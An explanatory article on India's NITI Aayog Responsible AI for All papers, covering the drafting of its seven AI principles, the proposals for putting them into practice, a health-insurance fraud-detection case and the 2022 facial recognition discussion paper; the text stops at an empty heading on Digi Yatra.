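# NITI Aayog's Responsible AI for All papers: India's 2021 AI principles and what became of them

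## How the seven principles were drafted and what they say (2018 to February 2021)

Responsible AI for All is a series of papers on artificial intelligence (AI) from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Part 1 (February 2021) sets out seven principles for the use of AI in India and derives them from the Indian Constitution. Part 2 (August 2021) proposes ways to put the principles into practice. A third paper, a draft from November 2022, applies them to facial recognition. India had no general framework for AI when the series began, and none of the papers has legal force.

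### NITI Aayog and the 2018 strategy

NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India, and *aayog* is Hindi for "commission". The government set up NITI Aayog in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission. It does research, brings ministries and outside experts together, and advises, but it cannot pass laws, write binding regulations or fine anyone. Parliament, the ministries and sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India hold those powers. One of them must adopt a NITI Aayog principle before it binds a company or a government department.

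NITI Aayog's work on AI began with the 2018–19 budget speech, in which the finance minister told it to establish a national programme on AI, according to SPRF's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025). In June 2018 NITI Aayog responded with the National Strategy for AI, a discussion paper with the slogan "AI for All". The strategy named health, education, agriculture, smart cities and mobility as the sectors where government should lead. Its recommendations covered research, skills, adoption and guidelines for responsible AI, according to NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2021), or Part 1.

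The papers grew out of that fourth heading. NITI Aayog took up ethics to protect citizens and because it thought people would not use AI on a large scale unless they trusted it.

### The July 2020 draft

NITI Aayog drafted the principles with the World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based foundation, through the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. According to the Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India*, the centre organised a workshop in December 2019, and NITI Aayog presented the resulting working document to AI ethics experts on 21 July 2020.

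SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal group in Delhi, filed a right-to-information request to learn who had taken part. Its *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* shows that the December speakers came from the consultancy Accenture, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the Supreme Court bar. The July speakers were John Havens of the engineering association IEEE and the American law professor Gary Marchant. SFLC.in counted only two civil society organisations at the event, the Observer Research Foundation and Vidhi, both policy research institutes.

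The working document, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), is a set of slides. It divides the harms of AI into direct harms, which affect people subject to a particular system, and indirect harms, which spread through society as AI comes into general use. It compares the rules in Singapore, the European Union and the United States, and finds that India had no guidelines specific to AI. It then lists the seven principles under the names they have today, with no text beneath them. Tanvi and Prakash, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, pointed out at the time that NITI Aayog had not explained what any of the principles meant.

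Sources give different dates for the public consultation. The draft is often dated to 21 July, the day of the expert meeting, but SFLC.in dated its public release to 29 July in a letter to NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, and to 30 July in a later post. The first deadline was almost certainly 10 August, the date given in the letter, the post, and Tanvi and Prakash. Another SFLC.in page gives 31 July, which looks like a mistake because it would have left the public only a day or two to respond. SFLC.in's letter noted that India's policy on pre-legislative consultation calls for 30 days, and asked for time until at least 29 August. One version of the slides gives a deadline of 20 August, presumably a first extension. The final deadline was 28 August, 30 days after 29 July.

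More than one version of the draft slides seems to have circulated, which complicates any comparison with the final paper. India TV's *AI expected to boost India's annual growth by 1.3 per cent* mentions a proposal to put AI ethics into university courses, and the comments from the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, cite a slide on the same subject. The text of the version with the 20 August deadline contains no such proposal.

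### What the commenters asked for and what changed

The names of the principles stayed the same after the consultation, but the sentence introducing them changed. The draft with the 20 August deadline bases the principles on the aim of ensuring that AI "is used beneficially", while Part 1 bases them on the aim that AI systems be "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights". The second aim is harder to meet. A welfare system can benefit most people in a district and still deny a few of them something the state owes them, which only a standard based on rights would count as a failure.

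Mohandas, Basu and Tandon's *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (2020), which the Centre for Internet and Society posted on 14 August, had asked for this in nearly the same words. Mohandas and colleagues objected to a principle of "not causing harm", which they found on the slide listing the principles, and wanted systems "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights". If they described their copy of the working document accurately, the foundation changed twice, from avoiding harm to benefit and then to rights.

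The similar wording does not show that their comment caused the change, and NITI Aayog did not say in Part 1 which comments it had accepted. The draft already had a slide deriving the principles from the Constitution, and the World Economic Forum described them as built on fundamental rights during the consultation. NITI Aayog may have added the new sentence simply to make the list consistent with the slide before it.

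Two other edits closely match requests from Mohandas and colleagues. They complained that the draft did not clearly distinguish the "user" of a system, such as a police officer with a facial recognition tool, from the people the officer uses it on. The draft's question about whether "users" can understand a decision became, in Part 1, a question about "relevant stakeholders", a group that explicitly includes the people the decision affects. Mohandas and colleagues also wanted some attention to AI as a means of access to services, for example through voice interfaces and support for more languages. Part 1 has a line on regional-language chatbots and voice interfaces for welfare services.

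Part 1 did not adopt their more demanding requests. They proposed a moratorium on AI in policing and the courts until its effects were better known, which Part 1 does not include. They asked NITI Aayog to consider women workers, who are scarce in the formal economy and proportionally more exposed to automation, but Part 1's passage on jobs mentions gig workers and not women. They wanted contracts with private suppliers to settle liability, audits and the disclosure of source code if someone challenges an algorithm in court. Part 1 recommends that procurement documents assign responsibilities, but does not mention source code. Their request on redress was partly met. The final text calls for affordable and accessible complaint procedures, but does not require that people be able to complain without digital tools.

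SFLC.in made three main points about the draft. It wanted the names of the experts consulted, and Part 1 has a page of acknowledgements that includes Google, the Vidhi Centre and several professors, and credits Microsoft with enabling the legal input. It also wanted examples of AI doing good, and Part 1 opens with several, including crowd-monitoring cameras at the 2019 Kumbh Mela festival and a smartphone tool for finding underweight newborns. Its most serious objection was that the draft did not tell a citizen harmed by AI which law applied or what remedy was available. Part 1 describes the existing statutes at more length and acknowledges that India has no overarching law on AI. It also weakens the draft's claim that legal protection "largely exists", saying only that some relevant legislation exists in certain cases, but it still does not explain how a harmed citizen could get a remedy.

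The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi also responded to NITI Aayog. Kakkar and Singh reused much of that response in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, written for a second government consultation, but they added to it, so some of the requests may not have been in the original. They called for human oversight in proportion to risk, a checklist for bias, a way for organisations to share information about failures, an AI ombudsperson, and "model cards", short documents that report how a trained model performs under various conditions. They also urged a higher standard for government than for business, because public systems affect so many people's rights. NITI Aayog described model cards in an appendix and included checks for bias in a self-assessment guide, but left out the ombudsperson and the sharing of information about failures.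 None of the seven principles requires human oversight or holds government to a higher standard.

### From harms to constitutional rights

Part 1 collects harms, identifies the constitutional rights they touch, and then states principles. NITI Aayog chose the harms from expert consultations, a review of deployments around the world, and interviews with agencies that use AI in India. It sorted them into "systems considerations", which concern people affected by a particular system, and "societal considerations", which also concern everyone else.

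There are seven systems considerations, most of them with a case attached:

- Developers may not understand a system well enough to deploy it safely. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking at the background.
- People may be unable to learn why a system reached a decision. Many hospitals abandoned IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave doctors no reason to change their minds when it disagreed with them.
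- A system may be biased. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool learned from ten years of résumés to prefer men.
- Errors may exclude people from services or benefits.
- Nobody may be clearly accountable. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, it was hard to divide liability between the safety driver, the company and the technology.
- Systems may invade privacy. Clearview AI built a facial recognition tool from more than three billion images taken from social media.
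- Attackers may manipulate a system. Researchers made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence, by adding a little noise to the picture.

The two societal considerations are job losses and malicious psychological profiling. NITI Aayog's example of such profiling is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app that 270,000 Facebook users had installed exposed the data of up to 87 million people, 562,455 of them in India.

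NITI Aayog then relates these harms to the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion, race, caste and sex, and Article 15 also lets the state make special provision for disadvantaged groups. Article 21 protects life and liberty, and Indian courts have interpreted it to include rights to privacy and healthcare. Article 38 directs the state to reduce economic inequality. It is one of the "directive principles", which are meant to guide policy but which courts cannot enforce.

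NITI Aayog places constitutional morality above all of this. Under this doctrine, constitutional values prevail over the moral attitudes of the majority. NITI Aayog cites *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, two cases about the criminalisation of gay sex. Any national set of AI ethics raises the awkward question of whose ethics they are, and the doctrine answers it. In a country deeply divided by caste and religion, an appeal to prevailing social values could favour the largest group, and constitutional morality gives minorities a principle to invoke against such an appeal.

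The treatment of wrongful exclusion shows how the method works. Part 1 starts from the fact that AI systems are probabilistic and make mistakes, and adds that a system can score well on accuracy while failing on another measure. In an invented example, a welfare department uses a system to screen 10,000 people, 500 of whom are entitled to a benefit. The system wrongly rejects 200 of the 500 and judges everyone else correctly. It is 98 percent accurate, but it has denied the benefit to 40 percent of the people entitled to it.

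If the benefit is health insurance, Article 21 applies, because several High Courts have held that the right to life includes healthcare and access to health insurance. Article 14 applies too, since the 200 people stand in the same position as the 300 whom the system accepted. From here the line runs to the third principle, on inclusivity and non-discrimination, under which an AI system should "strive to ensure" that unfair exclusion from services or benefits does not happen, and people should have an affordable and accessible way to complain. (The paper's one Indian case study, on fraud detection in public health insurance, describes a safeguard of this kind: treatment continues while officials look into a suspicious claim.)

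The principle requires only an effort, whereas the Constitution gives the 200 people a right. NITI Aayog lists the articles in one box and the principles in another, leaving the reader to make most of these connections. No principle deals with the loss of jobs, although it is a societal consideration and Article 38 is its constitutional counterpart. NITI Aayog instead proposes research, retraining and the protection of gig workers.

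### What the principles require

The final text gives each principle between one and four sentences. The duties in Part 1 are these:

| Principle | Duties |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Deploy systems as intended, with safeguards. Minimise risks to all stakeholders. Monitor the system throughout its life. Have redress, care and compensation in place for unintended or unexpected harm. |
| Equality | Treat people equally when the circumstances relevant to the decision are the same. |
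| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Do not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity. Do not deepen divisions of religion, race, caste, sex, descent or place of birth. Strive to prevent unfair exclusion from services and benefits. Offer redress that everyone can afford and reach. |
| Privacy and security | Keep training data private and secure. Give access only to authorised people, with safeguards. |
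| Transparency | Record how the system is designed and how it works. Open the record to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible". |
| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system answers for their actions. Assess its risks and its direct and indirect impact. Audit it internally and, if required, externally. Create a way to seek redress. |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | Promote positive human values. Do not disturb social harmony between communities. |

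The principles are much more detailed than in 2020, when they were only named. Redress appears under three of the seven, and a regulator could turn the duties of compensation, impact assessment and audit into rules. But the text does not specify who owes these duties, most clearly in the case of compensation. NITI Aayog explains at length why liability is hard to assign when many parties contribute to a system, then calls for compensation without saying which of them should pay.

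The transparency principle applies only "to the extent possible", but the text does not specify what limits this covers or who decides. The phrase could refer to technical limits, since nobody can fully explain some models, or to trade secrets or police secrecy. A vendor that refuses to show its system to an auditor can therefore claim to have complied. The accountability principle has a similar gap, because external audit applies only "if required" and nobody is responsible for requiring it.

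Read literally, the privacy principle covers only the data used to train a system, not the data the system gathers about people once it is running. It would therefore not apply to a camera network that identifies passers-by, although surveillance is the first example in Part 1's discussion of privacy.

The seventh principle is the vaguest and fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Its single sentence says that AI should not disturb "social harmony" in any way. The 2020 draft slides suggest what NITI Aayog had in mind. Their passage on psychological profiling warns of "social disharmony" and cites the spread of hate speech in Myanmar before ethnic violence there. Part 1 keeps the reference to harmony but omits the Myanmar example, so the principle could just as well apply to a tool that exposes caste discrimination and angers those who practise it. Constitutional morality exists to protect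 minorities when the majority takes offence, and a duty never to disturb harmony can work against that protection.

Part 1 also limits its subject to "narrow AI", meaning systems built to solve specific problems that would ordinarily need a domain expert. It explicitly sets aside the wider ethical questions of artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence (machines that would match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking). This was a reasonable way to keep the paper short in early 2021, when the Indian systems under consideration were fraud detectors and screening tools. But it left the principles poorly suited to the general-purpose chatbots that followed, which are not built for one problem or limited to one kind of decision.

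### The academic critique

The main scholarly assessment of the paper is *Critical Analysis of "Responsible AI #AIforAll"* (Than, Gupta and Jauhar, 2021), which examines Part 1 as a policy text. It appeared that October in the proceedings of an information ethics workshop and is kept in the University of Illinois repository. Research on government AI ethics had mostly used documents from richer countries, and Than, Gupta and Jauhar thought this one might become a model for other developing countries. They criticised it for a lack of Indian context, a deterministic framing, "epistemic incompleteness" and inaccuracies, and recommended ways to improve how such documents are produced.

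The first fault is real, but it does not extend to the paper's legal half. Of the eight boxes in Part 1 that illustrate the systems considerations, only the one on health insurance is Indian. The others feature American companies, a Hong Kong investor and laboratory experiments. The paper names caste as a ground of bias but gives no example of caste bias. Its Indian examples are nearly all success stories, so a reader could conclude that AI goes wrong mainly abroad. The constitutional reasoning in the legal half, however, is thoroughly Indian, and Mohandas and colleagues had praised the draft as the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights.

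Part 1 often frames technology deterministically, as arriving by its own momentum and requiring society to adjust. NITI Aayog expects AI to become "ingrained" in society and wants workers to adapt to a changing landscape. The self-assessment guide does ask for an ethics committee to review a system before deployment, which implies that the committee could refuse. However, the paper does not identify any use of AI that India should do without.

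NITI Aayog's account of its method supports the charge of epistemic incompleteness, if that means some kinds of knowledge are missing. NITI Aayog drew its considerations from experts, published cases and agencies that deploy AI. It also held workshops with civil society and took public comments. But it reports no interviews with people who had lost a ration or a pension because of a faulty system, and they would have known most about the fourth consideration.

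The paper contains a few obvious inaccuracies. Part 1 credits a finding about automation to "the Oxford Economic Forecast", but the footnote cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey. It also misspells the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law on financial data. The legal errors matter more because the paper bases its authority on the Constitution. It lists Article 38 as a fundamental right, which it is not, and attributes to it a directive on living wages that is in Article 43. It also presents *Naz Foundation* as a Supreme Court ruling, but the Delhi High Court decided that case in 2009. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in 2013, then adopted the High Court's view in *Navtej Johar* in 2018. The doctrine is still sound law, and none of these errors changes what the seven principles require.

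## How the principles were to be put into practice (November 2020 to August 2021)

In November 2020, three months before it published the final principles in Part 1, NITI Aayog released a second set of slides for comment, its *Working Document* on enforcement mechanisms. This draft became Part 2 in August 2021, with a new title and several important changes.

The consultation was again short. According to SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"*, the slides came out on 18 November with a deadline of 15 December, less than the 30 days in the government's consultation policy. (The Tribune's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* is datelined 17 November, so the slides may have been public a day earlier.) NITI Aayog later moved the deadline to 15 January 2021.

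### The enforcement draft

The draft proposed a national oversight body, the Council for Ethics and Technology (CET), with seven roles. It would keep the principles up to date, support research, clarify responsible behaviour through standards and guidelines, widen access to data and tools, run education programmes, coordinate the sector regulators, and represent India in international discussions of AI.

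The CET would advise existing regulators, because NITI Aayog thought they were best placed to enforce rules. The CET's oversight role would not include investigating or penalising anyone. Its guidelines could become compulsory in public procurement, where the government sets the terms as the customer, and for high-risk uses by companies.

A government body buying an AI system could set up an ethics committee to follow it through procurement, development and operation. The committee would be accountable for adherence to the principles. It would assess the likely harms and benefits, examine the plan for reducing the risks, and recommend whether to approve the system. It would also decide whether the system needed an external audit, a decision that Part 1 did not assign to anyone.

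The slides include model terms for these committees. Each would have a chairperson, a secretary from the organisation, a data scientist, a sector expert, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and a representative of the "user community". No member could have a conflict of interest. The committee would keep a written record of every review, covering the risks, the plan for reducing them and the members' comments. It would ensure that people could complain cheaply about the system's decisions, and that the organisation protected whistleblowers who reported unethical practices.

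This was the most concrete mechanism in either version of the paper, but NITI Aayog did not specify who would appoint the members, whether the public could read the reviews, or what would happen if a department ignored a recommendation. The phrase "user community" also repeated the ambiguity that Mohandas and colleagues had criticised in the July draft, because the people who most need a representative are often not the system's users.

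For companies, NITI Aayog preferred to start with voluntary self-regulation. It reasoned that private investment in AI lagged in India, that nobody yet fully understood the local risks, and that public awareness and market pressure had led companies elsewhere to regulate themselves. The last reason is weak, since market pressure only works for people who are customers and know that an algorithm is involved. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool is often not a customer and doesn't know the tool was used. For high-risk uses, the government could require companies to follow guidelines and prove it through self-declaration or an independent audit. NITI Aayog asked the public how to identify such uses.

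### What the commenters wanted

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, questioned the extent of the oversight body's role and called for concrete overarching principles and robust regulation of the private sector, according to its *Going beyond hashtags*. It also asked for restrictions on certain uses of AI, based on an assessment of their risks. The draft placed no use off limits, although an ethics committee could have advised against a particular system.

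NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry association, questioned whether India needed an oversight body at this stage in *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020). It then arranged for its members to discuss the draft with NITI Aayog on 9 December (Daily Host News, *NASSCOM submits feedback on working document titled Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible #AIforAll*).

BSA, a software lobby whose members include Amazon Web Services, IBM and Microsoft, made more specific requests. BSA (2021) supported the risk-based approach and an advisory council, but thought the document's title suggested a new regulator and asked NITI Aayog to remove all references to "enforcement mechanisms". It wanted procurement guidelines to apply only to high-risk uses or sectors and not to favour Indian products. It also opposed national standards, arguing that a patchwork of them would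 make AI products more expensive to develop and sell abroad.

### Regulation by risk

Part 2 is Satish and Syal's *Approach Document for India* (2021), which NITI Aayog produced in partnership with the World Economic Forum. Its central recommendation is risk-based regulation, with stricter rules where the potential for harm is greater. The wording of this recommendation closely follows that of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Risk depends on the setting as well as the software, since the same kind of face recognition can unlock a phone or watch a crowd. Regulators should therefore assess the whole system, including the people who operate it, and count both direct and indirect effects.

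The approach sorts uses of AI into three groups:

- Where the risk is low, the government should keep the regulatory burden small and rely on self-regulation and awareness campaigns. Some supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints may still be necessary.
- Where the risk is unclear, regulators can use policy sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and often under lighter rules, or controlled deployments. They watch the results and then decide what rules to write.
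- Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government "should consider" closer scrutiny and compulsory responsible AI practices.

Even in the highest group, the government need only consider regulation, and no category of uses is forbidden. Satish and Syal describe the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which would ban a limited set of uses, but they do not recommend a ban for India or explain why not. The Internet Freedom Foundation's request for restrictions on particular uses had little visible effect.

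Sector regulators would stay in charge "for the time being", to avoid conflicting rules and extra paperwork. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market, already required financial firms to report their use of AI, and the National Digital Health Mission had set up a sandbox for health products. This approach works best in sectors with a strong regulator. Policing has no regulator comparable to the Securities and Exchange Board. Satish and Syal argue that the legal provisions on electronic evidence do not cover the growing use of biometrics or of algorithms for predictive policing, and that an amendment or a separate law may be needed.

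### What government, companies and researchers would do

Regulation is the first of four areas of government action in Part 2. The second, policymaking, includes funding research on how AI affects marginalised communities and releasing more data. The government collects detailed data on people at every income level but mostly publishes summary statistics, which are of little use for training a model or checking whether it is fair. Releasing the underlying records would help, but would require privacy protections.

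The third area is training, which would differ by role. Officials who approve projects would learn how machine learning works and how to buy it, operators would learn a system's limits, and people affected by it would learn their rights and how to complain. The fourth area is procurement. Satish and Syal propose template documents for buying AI, and want contracts to state who is liable if someone uses a system in violation of the principles.

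Companies would mostly act voluntarily, through internal ethics boards, self-assessment and external audits. Start-ups could keep costs down by making one member of the leadership team responsible for AI ethics and by using free courses and tools. The government would create demand for these practices by requiring them of anyone selling it an AI system, and could also require them for high-risk private uses.

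Part 2 recommends teaching AI ethics from secondary school onwards. It also proposes that India's existing ethics review boards, which mostly handled clinical and biomedical research, take on AI projects and add members from the humanities and social sciences. The government might also require researchers who apply for AI funding to submit a statement of social impact. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a similar requirement in 2020, and some researchers complained that there was no clear way to predict impact.

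### The Council for Ethics and Technology

The CET would connect these measures. Satish and Syal describe it as an independent think tank covering all digital technology, with experts in computer science, law, the relevant sectors, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security and cybersecurity. Civil society, industry and standards bodies would also have seats.

The CET would help ministries draft laws, help regulators write rules for AI, and look for inconsistencies between them. It would work with sector authorities to identify high-risk uses, write model procurement documents, and guide state governments that wanted committees of their own. It could also draw on the experience of states such as Tamil Nadu, which already had a policy for evaluating AI systems before their public release.

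The CET would have had no power to inspect a system, stop a deployment, hear a complaint or impose a fine. NITI Aayog described it as independent but did not propose a method of appointment, a fixed term for members or a source of funds. The two foreign models in Part 2, from Britain and Singapore, both sat under a government department or agency, and it is unclear whether the CET would have done the same.

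### What changed between the draft and Part 2

| Subject | Draft, November 2020 | Part 2, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Enforcement mechanisms | Operationalizing principles |
| Review of public AI projects | An ethics committee is accountable for adherence, recommends whether to approve the system and documents each review | A mechanism similar to an expert advisory committee "may be formulated", depending on the project |
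| High-risk private uses | Government may require adherence, with proof by self-declaration or independent audit | Government may require responsible practices, with no stated form of proof |
| Standards | International where possible, local where necessary | Based primarily on Indian conditions, international where goals are common |
| The CET | Advisory, with dedicated resources for each role | Advisory and independent, with a wider membership but no mention of resources |
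| Publicly funded research | Funders may require institutions to adopt responsible AI structures | Government may consider requiring a statement of impact |

BSA had asked for the new title, but its request may not have been the reason for the change. The foreword to Part 1 had already used the word "operationalization", and "enforcement" still appears in the text of Part 2. NITI Aayog went against BSA's advice on two other points. Its procurement requirement covers all government purchases of AI, and it gave Indian conditions more weight in setting standards than the draft had.

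The biggest loss was the ethics committees. Their replacements would still bring together technical, legal and social science experts to make sure projects follow the principles, but Part 2 does not provide for a representative of the people affected, written reviews, rules on conflicts of interest or a duty to protect whistleblowers. Satish and Syal warn against procurement procedures that cause delay or exist only to issue clearances, which may explain the change. The CET was supposed to write procedures for the new committees and could have restored some of the missing features. NITI Aayog's 2022 paper on facial recognition again proposed an ethical committee, Kumar reported in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*.

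Part 2 also restates the seven principles in a box, in shorter form. The box leaves out compensation, monitoring, impact assessment, the duty to set up an auditing process, and redress, which Part 1 includes under three principles. Its transparency principle does still call for systems to be open to outside audit. The omissions look like abridgement rather than a change of policy, because the box is in a background chapter that recaps Part 1, and later chapters still call for complaint procedures and for attention to risk throughout a system's life. But an official who read only Part 2 would get a much weaker idea of what the principles require.

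### A test case: fraud detection in public health insurance

Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana (PM-JAY) is India's public health insurance scheme. It pays hospitals for treatment so that patients don't have to. The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, uses a private vendor's AI system to look for fraudulent claims.

According to Part 1, a flag from the system never stops treatment. The system sends its reasons for the flag to the state's anti-fraud unit, where people investigate. The hospital receives its money once it has resolved all the queries. A mistaken flag therefore takes up the hospital's time and costs it money, but does not directly leave a patient untreated. A hospital that often waited for payment might become less willing to admit PM-JAY patients.

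The procurement terms also discourage mistakes. The authority reserved 8 percent of the bid evaluation for how well a system could use feedback to reduce false positives (honest claims flagged as fraud) and handle errors. Part of the vendor's payment depends on the ratio of true positives to the "total amount of cases". To keep the vendor from flagging too few cases, the terms set a minimum number and value of frauds it must find.

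The effect of the payment rule depends on which cases make up the total. Suppose there are 100,000 claims. A cautious system flags 1,000 of them, of which 600 are fraudulent, and an aggressive one flags 2,000, of which 800 are fraudulent. If the total means flagged claims, the cautious system scores 60 percent and the aggressive one 40 percent. If it means all claims, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8 percent, and the vendor earns more with the aggressive system, which flags 1,200 honest claims instead of 400. The first reading fits the authority's stated aim of minimising false positives, but Part 1 does not specify which total is meant.

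Part 1's voluntary self-assessment guide can be used to check the arrangement. It covers the stages from defining the problem, through data and training, to monitoring the finished system. The fraud system does well on several questions because humans take part in consequential decisions, investigators see reasons for each flag, and the vendor has a financial interest in accuracy. The emphasis on learning from feedback partly meets the guide's call for continuing improvement.

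Other safeguards are missing from NITI Aayog's account. The guide calls for an ethical committee to assess possible harm at the start and review the system before deployment, but the account mentions no such committee. The guide recommends an accessible and ideally free complaint procedure, but a hospital can apparently only answer the investigators' queries. It recommends measuring error rates for different groups, whereas the payment rule uses one overall ratio, which could hide a much higher rate of false flags among, say, small rural hospitals. It also includes questions about who can see personal data, who may change the system after launch and whether outsiders can audit it. The contract or the authority's own rules may cover some of this, but Part 1 does not show whether they do.

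### Whether anyone would have to act

The Observer Research Foundation reviewed Part 2 mostly favourably. It called the approach "creditable" and preferred it to traditional regulation, in which an authority writes detailed rules and punishes violations, because nobody can foresee every use of AI. But it found three gaps. NITI Aayog had not defined a scale of risk or a matrix for scoring likelihood and consequences. It had no plan for applying the principles to systems already in use, such as the face recognition that some schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu used to take attendance. It also had not set membership criteria for the CET.

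The missing scale is the most serious of these gaps, because the approach depends on sorting uses by risk. NITI Aayog had asked the public for a method in the draft, then left the task to the CET. ORF's point about membership needs some qualification, since Part 2 lists the kinds of expertise required but does not explain how to choose the members. That omission matters because four AI committees set up in 2018 by MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, had included no legal experts or social scientists.

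There is a good case for leaving AI regulation to each sector's regulator. A financial regulator understands lending better than a general AI authority would, and it already has legal powers and staff. Parliament would have struggled to write a lasting AI law in 2021, when the technology was changing quickly and India had little experience of its harms. NITI Aayog could not have given the CET binding powers in any case.

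But Part 2 can take effect only if several bodies each choose to act. The government would have to create the CET, the CET and the regulators would have to agree on which uses are high-risk, and a ministry or regulator would then have to issue a rule. Part 2 sets no deadline for these steps and does not require ministries to reply to the CET's advice. NITI Aayog was also not the lead agency by then. ORF notes that a committee under the government's principal scientific adviser had given MeitY that role in September 2020, after a period of confusion between the two.

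The objection is therefore stronger than the case for advisory governance, but it does not mean that India needed a powerful AI regulator. Part 2 could have proposed that ministries must answer the advisory council publicly, which can give a council real influence. It could also have kept the ethics committees for public systems that affect rights or benefits. Departments can write such conditions into their contracts without a new law or council, as the National Health Authority did when it made false positives part of the bidding.

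## How the principles were applied to facial recognition and Digi Yatra (2022 to 2026)

In November 2022 NITI Aayog tested the seven principles on a specific technology for the first time. *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft discussion paper that NITI Aayog wrote with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, covers facial recognition technology (FRT) and uses the airport scheme Digi Yatra as its case study. The public had until 30 November to comment. Two of the Vidhi researchers thanked in the paper, Ameen Jauhar and Jai Vipra, had already published work on police use of FRT in India.

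### Checking one face or searching many

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, turns its features into a set of numbers, and compares them with the numbers for a gallery of stored images. In one-to-one verification, it compares a person's face with a single stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In one-to-many identification, it searches a whole gallery to find out who someone is.

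People usually know when a system is verifying them, and they face the camera in good light. A street camera often captures people without their knowledge, at bad angles and in poor light. More comparisons also mean more chances of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. An impostor at a gate that checks one stored picture has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. A street camera with a watchlist of 10,000 people makes 10,000 comparisons for every passer-by. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 percent. With 50,000 innocent passers-by a day, the camera would wrongly flag about 4,800 of them. The operator could require a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people on the list.

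The consequences of an error also differ. A legitimate traveller whom the gate fails to recognise goes to a guard, while a false match on a police watchlist can lead to an arrest.

NITI Aayog sorts uses of facial recognition by purpose. Non-security uses, such as airport boarding or access to exam records, mostly rely on one-to-one verification and consent. Security uses, such as investigations and crowd monitoring, mostly rely on one-to-many searches without consent. NITI Aayog acknowledges that the categories overlap. An airport gate that searched the day's passenger list for a face would be running a small one-to-many search, even if everyone on the list had consented.

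Among security uses, NITI Aayog distinguishes live recognition from searches of recorded images, and says live recognition is attracting growing legal and ethical debate. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Brief explainer on Niti Aayog's discussion paper on facial recognition technology* (2022) objects that singling out live recognition makes other uses seem less worrying. One of NITI Aayog's own examples supports the objection. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man for shoplifting after software matched him to recorded security footage.

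### Errors and rights

The draft divides the risks into design-based and rights-based. The design-based risks include a system failing because of ageing, a beard, a mask or poor light, or because its training data lacks similar faces. NITI Aayog cites an audit that tested four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls and found average error rates of 0.5 percent for men and 3 percent for women. It also cites error rates of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34 percent for dark-skinned women, but those come from software that guesses a person's sex, not software that recognises who the person is.

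Other design risks concern the people and institutions around the software. Operators may trust a match too readily. Hackers may steal the images. An American border agency's pilot, for example, leaked about 184,000 pictures of travellers. Liability is also hard to assign, as Part 1 noted. Indian police forces have refused to give details of their systems, citing trade secrets, so anyone the software misidentifies has little chance of proving a fault.

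The main rights-based risk is "purpose creep", the use of images for a purpose people did not agree to. In NITI Aayog's example, a person gives a photograph to a national identity programme, which passes it to another agency for its facial recognition gallery. The second agency's system then mistakes a stranger for that person, who may be monitored or arrested as a result, so even a voluntary scheme can harm people who never joined it.

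NITI Aayog also fears that FRT will erode anonymity in public, and notes its use against protesters in several countries, including India. Yet in its list of design risks, it calls access to a pan-India database of faces and biometrics "essential" for a robust system. Such a database would help to reduce bias but would also be especially prone to purpose creep, a conflict the draft does not resolve.

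### The Puttaswamy test

The legal standard in the draft comes from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy under Article 21, including control over one's own information. The state may restrict this right only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate interest and is proportionate. In a second *Puttaswamy* judgment in 2018, the court divided proportionality into four parts. (NITI Aayog calls this a five-part test in an annex, but lists four.)

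Suppose a police force wants to put live FRT cameras in a railway station to find missing children. It would have to satisfy each of these requirements:

- **Legality:** A law must authorise the cameras. A police circular or a purchase order is not enough.
- **Legitimate goal:** Finding missing children qualifies. The police could not then use the cameras to identify protesters without justifying that separately.
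- **Suitability:** The cameras must actually help to find children. The police would need evidence of this, since children's faces change quickly and ageing is a known cause of error.
- **Necessity:** No equally effective method may restrict privacy less. Comparing photographs from children's shelters with missing-person reports might work as well without scanning every traveller.
- **Balance:** The effect on the people scanned, including those wrongly stopped, must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

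Digi Yatra mostly avoids this test because it is voluntary. NITI Aayog treats enrolment as an agreement between the passenger and the operator, and says *Puttaswamy* would apply if the scheme became mandatory "in any way". It is less clear when a voluntary scheme becomes mandatory in practice. If an airport closed most of its manual lanes, passengers would have little choice but to enrol. NITI Aayog wants airports to keep manual checks in the long run, but does not propose a minimum level of service for them.

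### How Digi Yatra works

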